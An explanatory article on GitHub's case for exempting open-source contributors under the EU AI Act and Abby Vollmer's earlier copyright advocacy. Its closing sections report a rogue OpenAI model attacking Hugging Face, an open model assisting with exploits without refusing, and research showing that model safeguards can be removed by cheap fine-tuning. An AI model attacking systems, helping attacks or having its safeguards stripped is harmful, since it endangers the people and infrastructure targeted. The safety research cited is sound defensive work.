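# GitHub's case for regulating AI deployers rather than open-source contributors, and Abby Vollmer's part in it

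## Who Abby Vollmer is and who spoke for GitHub on the AI Act

While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, GitHub argued that the law's duties should fall on whoever places an AI system on the market or puts one to a high-risk use. GitHub wanted the law to exempt people who openly share code, models or other components for building such systems.

GitHub is a website where programmers store, publish and jointly edit software. Each project sits in a repository, a folder that keeps the history of every change. Many projects are open source, meaning their authors license anyone to use, study, change and share the work. GitHub counted 83 million developers on the platform, more than 22 million of them in Europe, in its position paper *EU AI Act* (2022). Microsoft has owned GitHub since 2018. GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI assistant for writing code, so it had its own interests in the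 AI Act, both as a host of open-source projects and as a seller of AI products.

Abby Vollmer was GitHub's Director of Platform Policy and Counsel. The work she signed covers copyright and websites' liability for what their users upload, and shows how GitHub argued about regulation before the AI Act existed.

### Risk classes and roles in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases, as Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. Its requirements depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems only under strict conditions. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure, or as safety parts of regulated products. Chatbots and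 generators of synthetic images or video fall under transparency rules, so that people know they are dealing with a machine or its output. Most other systems face few or no requirements.

A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many systems. Suppliers must, among other things, draw up technical documentation and give information to the companies that integrate their models, as the law firm Orrick notes in *The EU AI Act* (2024). Lawmakers added these rules to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, and much of GitHub's lobbying concerned them.

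Within each class, a party's duties depend on its role, and the two main roles are provider and deployer. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer*, called a "user" in earlier drafts, uses an AI system in a professional capacity. For high-risk systems, the provider has heavier duties than the deployer. It must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, have the system assessed for conformity with the law, and register it in an EU database. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs.

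Suppose a researcher publishes a language model in an open repository. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants and sells the tool under its own brand, and a retailer buys it to fill vacancies. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer instead builds the tool for its own use, it is both provider and deployer because it puts the system into service itself. A deployer can also become a provider later, for instance by substantially modifying a high-risk system or putting its own name on one.

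"Regulate deployers" is therefore a loose summary of what GitHub wanted. In everyday speech, a company "deploys" AI when it brings a working product to customers or runs one itself, and GitHub meant both. The Act calls the first kind of company a provider. In its 2022 paper, GitHub welcomed a parliamentary committee's draft that would pass a provider's obligations to the person who puts an open-source system into service. In the Act's terms, GitHub wanted duties for the providers and deployers of finished systems, and none for the researcher in the example, who had only published a component.

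The definition of "placing on the market" made the researcher's position uncertain. It covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so giving a model away does not by itself exempt its author from the law.

### Vollmer's role and the copyright exemption

On her GitHub author page, Vollmer says she builds the company's approach to content moderation, the rules for restricting or removing what users post. She also lists developing GitHub's policy positions, giving legal support and engaging with policymakers. A 2021 speaker profile, GitHub's *Abby Vollmer*, adds advocacy strategies and mobilising developers. Mike Linksvayer, GitHub's Head of Developer Policy, was another senior person in this field. In a December 2021 report on a United Nations forum about internet governance, GitHub listed Vollmer as a speaker on content moderation and Linksvayer as a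 speaker on open source and government.

Vollmer's fullest public record comes from the campaign over the EU Copyright Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2016. Article 13 of the draft (Article 17 in the final law) made platforms directly liable for copyrighted works that their users upload. In practice, this would push platforms towards upload filters, which scan each upload and block whatever looks like an infringement. Lawmakers had music and video services in mind, but Vollmer warned in March 2018, in GitHub's *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)*, that the wording also covered code.

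She argued that such filters are poorly suited to code. A programmer who chooses an open-source licence wants others to copy the work. A single program often contains pieces by many contributors under different licences, so a filter would raise many false alarms. If a filter removes a component by mistake, the software that relies on it stops working. She asked developers to write to policymakers and request an exclusion for software repositories.

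The Parliament and the Council of member governments responded within weeks with an exemption for non-profit platforms only. In GitHub's *EU policymakers respond to developers on upload filters* (2018), Vollmer wrote that this missed most open-source development, which takes place on platforms run by businesses, including GitHub. The Parliament dropped the non-profit condition in its vote of 12 September 2018. Vollmer's report on that vote, GitHub's *What's next for the EU copyright proposal?*, turned to the Council, which still had to do the same.

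In October 2018 she spoke in Brussels at an event that GitHub held with the software company Red Hat and OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open source in EU policy. GitHub's *EU copyright update*, her account of the visit, distinguishes whether a platform is a business from whether it profits from the open-source code that people post on it. The Council's draft had treated these as the same question. Felix Reda, then a member of the European Parliament, took up GitHub's warning and explained the business model behind this distinction. GitHub charges for commercial use of its services and uses the proceeds to host open-source projects for free.

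The text that negotiators agreed on in February 2019 exempts "open source software developing and sharing platforms", with no non-profit condition. The directive passed its final vote in April. The week before, GitHub told a public roundtable at the US Copyright Office that it had secured a "carveout", Vollmer wrote in a post for GitHub (2019).

It is hard to measure how much GitHub contributed to the exemption. *Fighting for developers*, on GitHub's policy site, presents it as a joint success with the developers the company mobilised. Vollmer reported in GitHub's *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019) that policymakers had told the company they were not thinking of software when they drafted the proposal. If so, GitHub had to correct an oversight rather than reverse a deliberate choice. Other groups, including the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, pressed the same point. The news site ITWeb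 gives the same sequence of events and cites Vollmer's reminder that the rest of Article 13 could still lead to filters.

GitHub also got a narrower exclusion than it had asked for. It had supported excluding software archives and repositories in general, and Vollmer warned that developers who host code outside the kind of platform named in the exclusion might still face liability.

During the copyright campaign, Vollmer also commented on AI when discussing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, which AI models rely on for training. In April 2018 she called such mining critical to AI and machine learning, and objected to a draft that would have allowed only non-profit research organisations to do it. In February 2019 she welcomed a wider exception that every member state had to adopt, though rightholders could opt out of it. Both remarks concern what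 a developer may copy, and in neither did she say who should be responsible for an AI system once it is in use.

### The safe-harbour posts and the later AI argument

In later posts, Vollmer set out the principle behind the copyright campaign. Her October 2020 post for GitHub, *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 1*, explained the American safe harbours, which are legal rules that shield a website from liability for what its users upload. She wrote that safe harbours generally put liability on the person who posts. Under US copyright law, a host escapes liability if it promptly takes material down after receiving a valid notice, and the user who posted the material can contest the removal. Without that protection, a single infringement claim can cost a host up to $150,000 in statutory damages, and a large platform has millions of users.

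GitHub published *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 2* in April 2021, the month the Commission proposed the AI Act. In it, Vollmer surveyed pending laws on online platforms from Australia to the United Kingdom and objected that most treated code-hosting sites like social media. She argued that regulation should match the level and type of risk on each kind of platform. Disinformation, for example, is a greater danger on consumer media, where posts spread quickly, than on a site for sharing code. She added that lawmakers should use other measures where those address a problem more directly than platform liability.

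GitHub's case on the AI Act closely resembles this earlier work, but the connection is an inference. The 2022 position paper cites the open-source exemptions in two proposed EU product laws as precedents and does not mention the Copyright Directive. The closest thing to a link is that, two weeks after the paper, GitHub described the copyright exemption as a past success in *Advocating for developers to the US Copyright Office* (2022), a post unrelated to AI.

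In both campaigns, GitHub accepted that a law was needed but complained that wording meant for one group of companies also covered people who share code. The remedy each time was an exemption for sharing, and the difficulty was how to treat commercial activity. The copyright negotiators had to decide whether a for-profit host could qualify. Five years later, GitHub and its allies were asking lawmakers to make clear that posting AI components in an open repository is not a commercial activity (Tech Brew, 2023).

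The two cases differ, however, on who should be liable. A safe harbour protects the host and leaves the uploader answerable. GitHub's proposal for AI would have relieved the uploader too, and placed responsibility on whoever builds or runs the finished system. That is a larger request, because a host has only stored a file, while the person who trained a model chose its data and shaped what it can do. The copyright exemption is a fair precedent for protecting GitHub as a platform, but a much weaker one for exempting the developers who use it.

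### Who signed GitHub's statements on AI

Vollmer has no known article, talk, consultation response or press remark on AI from 2022 to 2024. The newest post GitHub lists for her is a November 2021 piece on content moderation.

Other people spoke for the company on the AI Act. Thomas Dohmke, then its chief executive, addressed an open-source policy summit in Brussels in February 2023. He said in GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023) that these were his first remarks on public policy. In April GitHub and seven other organisations sent a letter to four members of the European Parliament (Open Future, *AI Act open source exemption*, 2023). Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer, wrote *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023) for *Fortune*, arguing that open-source developers should have a say. Tech Brew (2024) interviewed her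 in September 2024 about the AI Act and a Californian bill on AI safety.

The July 2023 coalition paper lists only organisations by name. One co-signatory, EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and releases open language models, also published it. Peter Cihon of GitHub's policy staff presented the paper in GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) and explained it to the press. His list of posts, with GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* at the top, also includes later pieces on AI policy. In June 2026 Margaret Tucker wrote for GitHub about proposed changes to California's AI Transparency Act.

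| Document | Date | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, position paper on the AI Act | 20 October 2022 | None named |
| GitHub, speech in Brussels | 3 February 2023 | Thomas Dohmke |
| Open Future, coalition letter to Parliament | April 2023 | Eight organisations, including GitHub |
| McKinley, article in *Fortune* | 17 July 2023 | Shelley McKinley |
| EleutherAI, coalition paper | July 2023 | Six organisations, including GitHub |
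| GitHub, post presenting the coalition paper | 26 July 2023 | Peter Cihon |
| GitHub, post on California's AI Transparency Act | 23 June 2026 | Margaret Tucker |

Vollmer's part is in real doubt only for the position paper of October 2022. The paper is unsigned, and her job description included developing policy positions, so she may have contributed to it. Linksvayer, Cihon or anyone else on the policy staff may also have contributed, and no published evidence favours one of them over the others. The paper's argument belongs to GitHub as a company.

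Felix Reda moved from the copyright campaign into GitHub's work on AI. As a member of the European Parliament, Reda had taken up GitHub's warning about upload filters. The German parliament's lobby register lists only Reda as lobbying for GitHub's German subsidiary, with open-source AI as a particular focus (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

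## Why sharing code or a model differs from supplying an AI system

GitHub's argument depends on the difference between a working AI system and the parts used to build it. A hiring tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants is a system, because it takes in data and produces results that affect people. A code library or a file of weights does neither until someone combines it with other software.

GitHub set out this distinction in its position paper of October 2022. It wrote the paper in response to a draft that the Czech presidency of the Council had circulated four weeks earlier, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). When GitHub published Dohmke's Brussels speech the following February, it linked to the paper as its policy paper on the Act.

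### Six layers of software

In the position paper, GitHub divided the software behind an AI system into six layers.

| Layer | What it does | GitHub's example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Lets people or other programs interact with the system | Streamlit |
| Model serving and monitoring | Runs the model and supplies it with data | TensorFlow Serving |
| AI model | Turns inputs into outputs, using weights learned in training | GPT-NeoX |
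| Training and evaluation | Manages the training and tests the result, for instance for bias | Sacred, Fairlearn |
| Algorithm selection | Specifies the method that the training will use | StyleGAN 2 |
| Infrastructure management | Spreads the computing across many processors | Kubernetes |

The bottom three layers produce the model. A developer specifies an algorithm, usually in code that uses a general framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Kubernetes distributes the work over many machines, and other tools track the training and test the resulting model, such as EleutherAI's language model GPT-NeoX. The top two layers put the model to use. Serving software loads it and passes data to it, and an interface such as a web page or a command line connects it to the outside world.

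GitHub claimed that the code in each layer, on its own, fell outside the Act, and that even the model was not enough to put a system into service. GitHub added in a footnote that the layers do not correspond to separate companies, since one developer may write all six and another only one. The claim therefore covers someone who publishes a single layer, but leaves open whether the Act applies when the same person publishes several together.

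### What GitHub asked lawmakers to change

GitHub's first recommendation was to add a sentence to the Act's preamble, which guides how courts read a law but does not bind them. It would have stated that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems. GitHub cited the Commission's original preamble, which called suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models "relevant third parties" who should cooperate with providers and users. GitHub took this to mean that such suppliers do not themselves put a system on the market, which the passage implies but does not state. GitHub also proposed rewording the passage so that only commercial suppliers would have to cooperate, and only in proportion to the risk.

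The second recommendation was for lawmakers to confirm that code-sharing platforms are not distributors, which would protect GitHub itself. The Council's draft defined a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Distributors of high-risk systems have to check that the provider has done its paperwork, which is impractical for a site that hosts millions of projects. GitHub compared code-sharing platforms to logistics companies, which carry parts between businesses without selling the finished product.

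The comparison works only if the repositories contain parts. If a user uploads a complete system, the platform needs another defence. The EU's safe-harbour rules for hosts, which the Council's draft left unchanged, offered one. Gorwa and Veale (2023) similarly argue in *Moderating model marketplaces* that sites hosting models might count as distributors under the Act's wording, but that this reading would conflict with the safe-harbour rules.

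GitHub also exercises more judgement over what it hosts than a haulage firm does over what it carries. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry, and later restored it. Vollmer wrote the post explaining the reversal, which GitHub based on a legal assessment of how the program worked. Gorwa and Veale use the episode to show how much technical and legal expertise a host needs to judge such complaints.

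Third, GitHub asked for a broader research exemption. The draft excluded "any research and development activity regarding AI systems", and GitHub wanted the exclusion to also cover sharing open-source code and AI models. Researchers routinely post the code behind a paper online. Without the addition, a regulator could accept that an experiment was research and still treat posting its code as supply to the market.

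Later legal analysis suggests that the worry was reasonable. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, conclude that the final Act's exemption for scientific research does not cover publication. A lawyer could argue that publishing is not part of research, since a scientist can complete an investigation without uploading anything. Yet major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models. Wernick and Meding also warn against an exemption so broad that companies could use it to escape their duties. GitHub's wording was open to that objection because it set no condition on who was sharing or why. An earlier version of the clause had excluded work that led to a system being placed on the market or put into service, but the September draft dropped this limit.

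The fourth recommendation was to delete a clause on pre-trained models, which others can adapt by fine-tuning (training them further on additional data). The draft imposed duties on suppliers of "general purpose AI systems", and the clause applied those duties even if the supplier released only a pre-trained model and left the fine-tuning to the user. A May 2022 text from the Council of the EU (2022), written under the French presidency, already contained this wording.

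If a general-purpose system could be used for a high-risk purpose or built into a high-risk system, its supplier would have to meet the high-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission. The supplier would also have to assess conformity, keep technical documentation for ten years and give information to companies building on the system. GitHub replied that fine-tuning is part of development, so a person who shares a model for others to fine-tune has not yet supplied a finished system. It feared that the duties would apply to researchers who did not intend to become commercial suppliers.

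The draft gave open-source developers some protection but little certainty. Its duties applied only to supply in the course of a commercial activity, though that could include giving a model away. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. The author of a popular open model would find it hard to deny having such reason.

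The clause also contradicted GitHub's claim that every layer was already outside the Act. The Council of the EU treated a pre-trained model as one form in which a company could market a general-purpose system. GitHub was therefore asking for a change to the draft as well as a clarification.

### Who would owe what for a CV-ranking model

Suppose a volunteer trains a model that scores CVs against job descriptions and posts the weights on GitHub under an open-source licence. A software firm adds a database and a web page for recruiters and sells the result as a hiring product. An employer uses the product to shortlist applicants.

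GitHub's proposal would leave the volunteer with no obligations under the Act, because the weights cannot rank anyone without further software and publishing them would count as research and development. As a non-commercial supplier, the volunteer would not have to help the firm comply, and a further amendment GitHub endorsed would have made this explicit. GitHub, as the host, would not be a distributor and would have no obligations either.

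The software firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and have most of the duties. It would have to manage risks for as long as the product was in use, record its design choices and its measures against bias, and ensure that the product was accurate and secure. The employer would have the lighter duties of a user.

The firm could not escape these duties by leaving the final choice to a recruiter. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement does not change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the guidelines, dated 19 May 2026, are not binding.

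This allocation makes the firm responsible for how the model treats job applicants, but the firm may lack information it needs. If the volunteer trained the model on past hiring decisions that favoured men, the model may favour men too. The firm can test the scores for this bias, but it cannot document how the volunteer collected the data if the volunteer kept no record. Applicants would still have legal protection, because the firm would then have to train a new model, find a better-documented one or keep the product off the market, at its own expense.

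The example is also less favourable to GitHub than one involving PyTorch or Kubernetes. The makers of those tools cannot foresee every use, whereas the volunteer built a model for a single purpose that the Act classes as high-risk. Gorwa and Veale found it "extremely unclear" when uploading a model designed for a particular purpose would count as putting it into service. GitHub argued that uploading a model should never, by itself, count as putting it into service.

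### Ready-to-run models, demos and general-purpose models

Now suppose the volunteer adds a short script that lets anyone rank a folder of CVs by typing one command. The repository as a whole can now produce an output, although the weights alone still cannot. GitHub's paper lists the command line as a type of interface, and the script also acts as the serving layer. By GitHub's account, the volunteer has now published the top three layers, which together look like a complete system. GitHub accepted that the Act should apply to open-source systems made available on the market as high-risk systems, so the volunteer might then have a provider's duties.

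If the volunteer leaves out the script, a user with some programming skill can write one in minutes with Transformers, a free library from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Whether the volunteer had published a model or a system would then depend on a few lines of code, though the danger to job applicants would be much the same either way.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw the line between a model and a system roughly where GitHub did. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They define a model as trained weights plus the architecture, which specifies how to calculate with those weights. A system adds an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. They also observe that companies often sell a model together with safety filters and standing instructions and call the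 whole package a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues consider the boundary useful only where it matches a difference in who can foresee and reduce the risks. It matches poorly in the case of the one-command script, which turns a model into a system without giving the volunteer any more control over who uses it.

A model with a ready-made web interface is easier to classify, because visitors can use it at once. Wernick and Meding think that even a research demo on a website can count as an AI system, and suggest that researchers could lower their legal risk by publishing only the weights. It is harder to identify the provider when the uploader did not make the interface. Hugging Face has by default added a small window to public model pages where visitors can try the model. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025),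 in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that one could argue that Hugging Face is then the provider, although it does not control the model. GitHub's comparison with a logistics company fails here, because Hugging Face, the carrier in this case, has assembled the product and is running it. The comparison still suited GitHub better in late 2023, because GitHub had not added comparable tools for running models.

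A dispute at Hugging Face shows the use and limits of separating a model from its interface. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on posts from an extremist section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try or deploy it with a click. That would have kept it from casual users while leaving the file available to researchers. The company eventually blocked all access, evidently because it decided that the file was a problem even without an interface.

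GitHub's distinction clearly places general-purpose models with models rather than AI systems, but this is little help in deciding who can best prevent harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators. Those that used another company's model and disclosed which one relied almost entirely on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. A flaw in one such model can therefore reach many products, whose makers would each have to find it separately. But duties on the model's developer would not always be enough. Both companies build invisible watermarks into some of their models to mark images as AI-generated, yet the researchers could not detect the watermark in many products that used those companies' models.

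Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show that harm can originate in a model or in the app built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the app rather than the underlying model, because components in the app had elicited the content. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data for training. It let the service return after OpenAI gave users more information, but the data may have remained in the model, and a company building a product on that model could not have removed it.

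## Why the duties should fall on whoever puts a system to use

GitHub and Peter Cihon gave four reasons for placing the duties on the company that builds or runs the finished system. They argued that risk depends on how people use AI, and that companies that build products can afford to comply, unlike volunteers. They also argued that contributors would stop sharing if the law treated them like companies, and that governments should pursue people who misuse AI rather than restrict a tool that most people use well.

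Cihon explained his reasons in a 2023 interview about the coalition paper on the AI Act. GitHub gave a fuller account in March 2024 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Risk depends on use

GitHub's filing (2024) compared AI models to software because both are general-purpose and the danger comes from particular applications. A model that writes fluent text can draft a school newsletter or a fraudulent email. Whoever builds a system around the model also decides which tools it can use and which filters check its answers. GitHub therefore wanted regulators to evaluate and regulate whole systems. It thought people who publish components as a public good should get support in adopting good practices, while companies that turn those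 components into usable products "should face heightened expectations".

GitHub divided the risks into reckless use, such as biased decisions, security holes and deployment in unsuitable settings, and malicious use, such as fraud, hacking, harassment and weapons design. The argument for regulating deployers is strongest for reckless use. If a company ranks job applicants with a model it never tested for that purpose, the company has made the decisive mistake.

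Some flaws, however, pass from a model into the products built on it. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, released *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a brief with more than 50 signatories. In it, Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued that general-purpose models can reproduce phone numbers, addresses, medical documents and prejudices from their training data. They held that only the model's developer can deal with such flaws, because companies downstream usually cannot inspect the training data. A law that covered only finished products would let large developers profit from those products without any responsibility for them. One signatory was the policy director of Hugging Face, which joined GitHub's coalition three months later.

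The word "only" goes too far, because a company can block answers that look like phone numbers and test the model for bias on its own task. But a filter leaves the data in the model and protects only that company's customers. The brief also leaves open what duties a volunteer should have. As Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out, it does not discuss open-source AI separately.

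EleutherAI, GitHub's coalition partner, later produced firmer evidence for the objection with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers can make a model safer to release by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Developers more often leave that material in, then train the model to refuse harmful requests or suppress dangerous knowledge. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo these safeguards with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

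The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Some models learned from the full data and others from data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons. The researchers measured this knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. A blocklist flagged every document that contained at least two suspect terms. The strictest filter discarded all of these, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second program to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

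The filtered models did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with conventional safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled the conventional safeguards, but it did not teach the filtered models the missing biology.

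A filtered model could still answer a question if the user supplied a passage containing the answer, and an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages beat every defence in the study. The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not much. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material than computing power. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxic language, in which case it would not prevent the hateful output that worried the signatories of the AI Now brief.

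Even so, the experiment identifies a safety measure that only the model's developer can take, and only before release, because a company that receives finished weights cannot retrain the model from scratch. GitHub's first reason therefore applies to risks that arise from the choice of task, but not to dangerous knowledge already in the weights. GitHub had allowed for this exception. It preferred rules on systems "absent specific evidence of model-level risks", and its list of research needs included restricting training data to make models safer.

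The computing power needed for filtering is a weak objection to it. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which is beyond most volunteers but a small addition for anyone able to train such a model.

Companies that build products on a model still share responsibility for its safety after its developer fixes it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that companies can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. The provider of a closed model can update it for every customer at once, but a corrected version of an open model reaches a product only when the product's maker installs it.

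### Who can afford to comply

Drafts of the AI Act would have required developers of foundation models to register and document them, and to run a quality management system. Cihon argued that students and hobbyists, unlike companies, can't hire staff to do this. He also thought it fair that a company that builds free components into a product for profit should do the legal work itself instead of passing it to the people who provided them. He observed that with ordinary software, the company that integrates open-source code already takes on the liability.

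Many code libraries are written by volunteers with little money and used by rich companies. This is less true of general-purpose models, because they are expensive to train. Cihon counted employees of large companies among open-source developers, and GitHub's filing mentions government-supported projects in China and the United Arab Emirates that released models with more than 100 billion weights. The business that downloads such a model may be a start-up with three employees. Like Cihon, Gebru and colleagues considered who has more resources, but they reached the opposite conclusion. They wanted the duties to fall on developers of general-purpose models, because many of them are among the largest technology companies.

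Inability to pay is therefore a good reason to exempt volunteers and small non-profits, but it does not justify exempting every open release. The coalition partly accepted this in July 2023 when, according to Tech Brew, it proposed baseline duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for models that companies deploy commercially or that pass some threshold.

Small deployers, such as the firm selling the CV-ranking product, may also lack information about the model. GitHub replied that openness helps them because they can study a model's code and documentation before deciding whether it suits their purpose. It even claimed that open models carry no more risk from reckless use than closed ones. This argument depends on what the developer publishes, and Tse and colleagues note that most leading models that people call open source come without their training data or training software.

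GitHub's own remedy was documentation. It asked governments to encourage model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, and thorough reports on the data. Making both compulsory for general-purpose models would give deployers some of the information they lack, and would be much less demanding for developers than a quality management system.

### Whether upstream duties would drive contributors away

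Open-source licences usually state that the author offers no warranty and accepts no liability. GitHub told the NTIA that these disclaimers make frictionless sharing possible. Someone who gives a program away earns no money from it to pay for a lawsuit. Cihon warned that contributors might stop if they had to meet rules better suited to companies, and that AI innovation in the EU would suffer widely. The loss could be large, since about 96% of software contains open-source components. GitHub cited an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to those who use it.

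However, a disclaimer governs only what the author owes to people who accept the licence, and a rejected job applicant has never seen it. A duty to document a model also does not make its developer liable for damage, so a developer could publish the documents and still disclaim liability for what others do with the model.

Gebru and colleagues criticised another kind of disclaimer, the exclusion of high-risk uses that the Council's draft accepted, and compared it to privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. GitHub had its own doubts about the "ethical" licences that some AI developers have adopted to forbid harmful uses. It told the NTIA that their terms are vague, conflict with one another and are hard to enforce, and concluded that the law should decide how people may use AI. That position is consistent with duties for deployers, but it also means that a developer cannot make a dangerous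 model safe by publishing it with a list of prohibited uses.

Experience since 2023 does not settle whether upstream duties would drive contributors away, because the final AI Act exempts much open-source work. Cihon's forecast for the Act was narrower than his general warning. He expected most open-source developers to carry on under the Parliament's version, but he thought that research non-profits releasing foundation models might face insurmountable barriers, that some organisations would hire compliance staff, and that much of the work would move outside the EU.

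A Californian law requires providers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when setting up an account and to pass an age range to applications. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the original text also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code. Some volunteer projects have no user accounts, and open-source groups warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the states concerned. Legislators then revised the text so that it covers finished consumer products rather than components, and excludes anyone whose licence lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software. Colorado took a similar approach. The groups that gave the warnings had a stake in the outcome, and the revision removed the reason for projects to withdraw.

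Developers have kept releasing open models, and at an increasing rate, as O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025. But large companies publish many of the best-known ones, so the total is weak evidence of what volunteers are doing. A better test would compare contributors who face new duties with similar contributors who do not. GitHub is well placed to help with such a comparison, because it publishes figures on software activity and supplies data on AI development to bodies such as the OECD. When Tech Brew asked McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, in 2024 whether the Act did enough for open source, she answered that this "remains to be seen".

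Slater argues that duties should match what a person knows and controls, a reason for protecting contributors that does not depend on predicting how they will react. The author of a code library cannot watch what strangers build with it, and so could not comply with a law that required this. By the same principle, though, the developer of a large model should answer for the choice of training data.

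### Malicious users of downloaded models

Cihon compared AI with email. Governments did not ban email over spam, and people developed protections against its abuse. The comparison works where a defender stands between the criminal and the victim. An email provider can filter a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. But nobody else sees the requests that a criminal types into a model on a private computer, so the defence has to come later. GitHub's filing mentions one such defence, screening the customers of companies that make DNA to order.

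Duties on deployers are useless against malicious users. Someone planning a cyberattack will not carry out a risk assessment or appoint a human supervisor. For malicious use, GitHub looked to criminal law, emergency planning and "societal resilience", meaning a society better prepared to withstand attacks. It also wanted close scrutiny of applications that make misuse easy, such as deepfake generators. Few people can retrain a model, more can run one, and far more can use an app, so regulating the apps would stop many casual offenders but not the skilled ones.

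GitHub argued against restricting the models themselves on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the harm that open release makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, books and internet searches. It conceded that open release adds some risk, since a downloaded model can run without filters or monitoring and its developer cannot recall it. States can train their own models, but individuals and small groups might gain something they could not otherwise get. GitHub still found that the evidence did not justify government restrictions, which would also fail to stop models released abroad. *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* adds that restrictions would probably do more to hinder beneficial use than to prevent crime.

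Researchers had already been debating this. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, weighed the risks and benefits of open release and considered other ways to achieve its aims. O'Brien and colleagues cite them on the dangers of modification and unmonitored use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, whom GitHub cited, proposed a method for measuring marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

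1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess how great the risk is without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Show what releasing the weights would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open release for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This supported GitHub's claim that restrictions lacked evidence, but did not show that open release was safe. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the NTIA also decided in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and advised the government to build capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved.

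Open models have since improved a great deal. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. The technology news site The Decoder reported that it remained well behind the best American models but helped to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and did not refuse to assist with attacks. When a developer trains a model to refuse, others can remove that training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* cites researchers who did so with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing.

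These tests measure what open models can do, not the crimes people commit with them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic data on how often and how badly AI causes harm remain limited for most risks. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open models need so much computing and expertise that well-resourced actors account for most of the misuse risk. This agrees with GitHub's point about scarce skills, but it comes from a framework that Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, helped write.

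Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, Hugging Face said it had needed a Chinese open model to fend off an attack by a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work (AsiaOne, *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, 2026). One incident cannot show whether open models help attackers or defenders more, but this one supports GitHub's insistence on comparing open models with closed ones, since the attacking model was closed.

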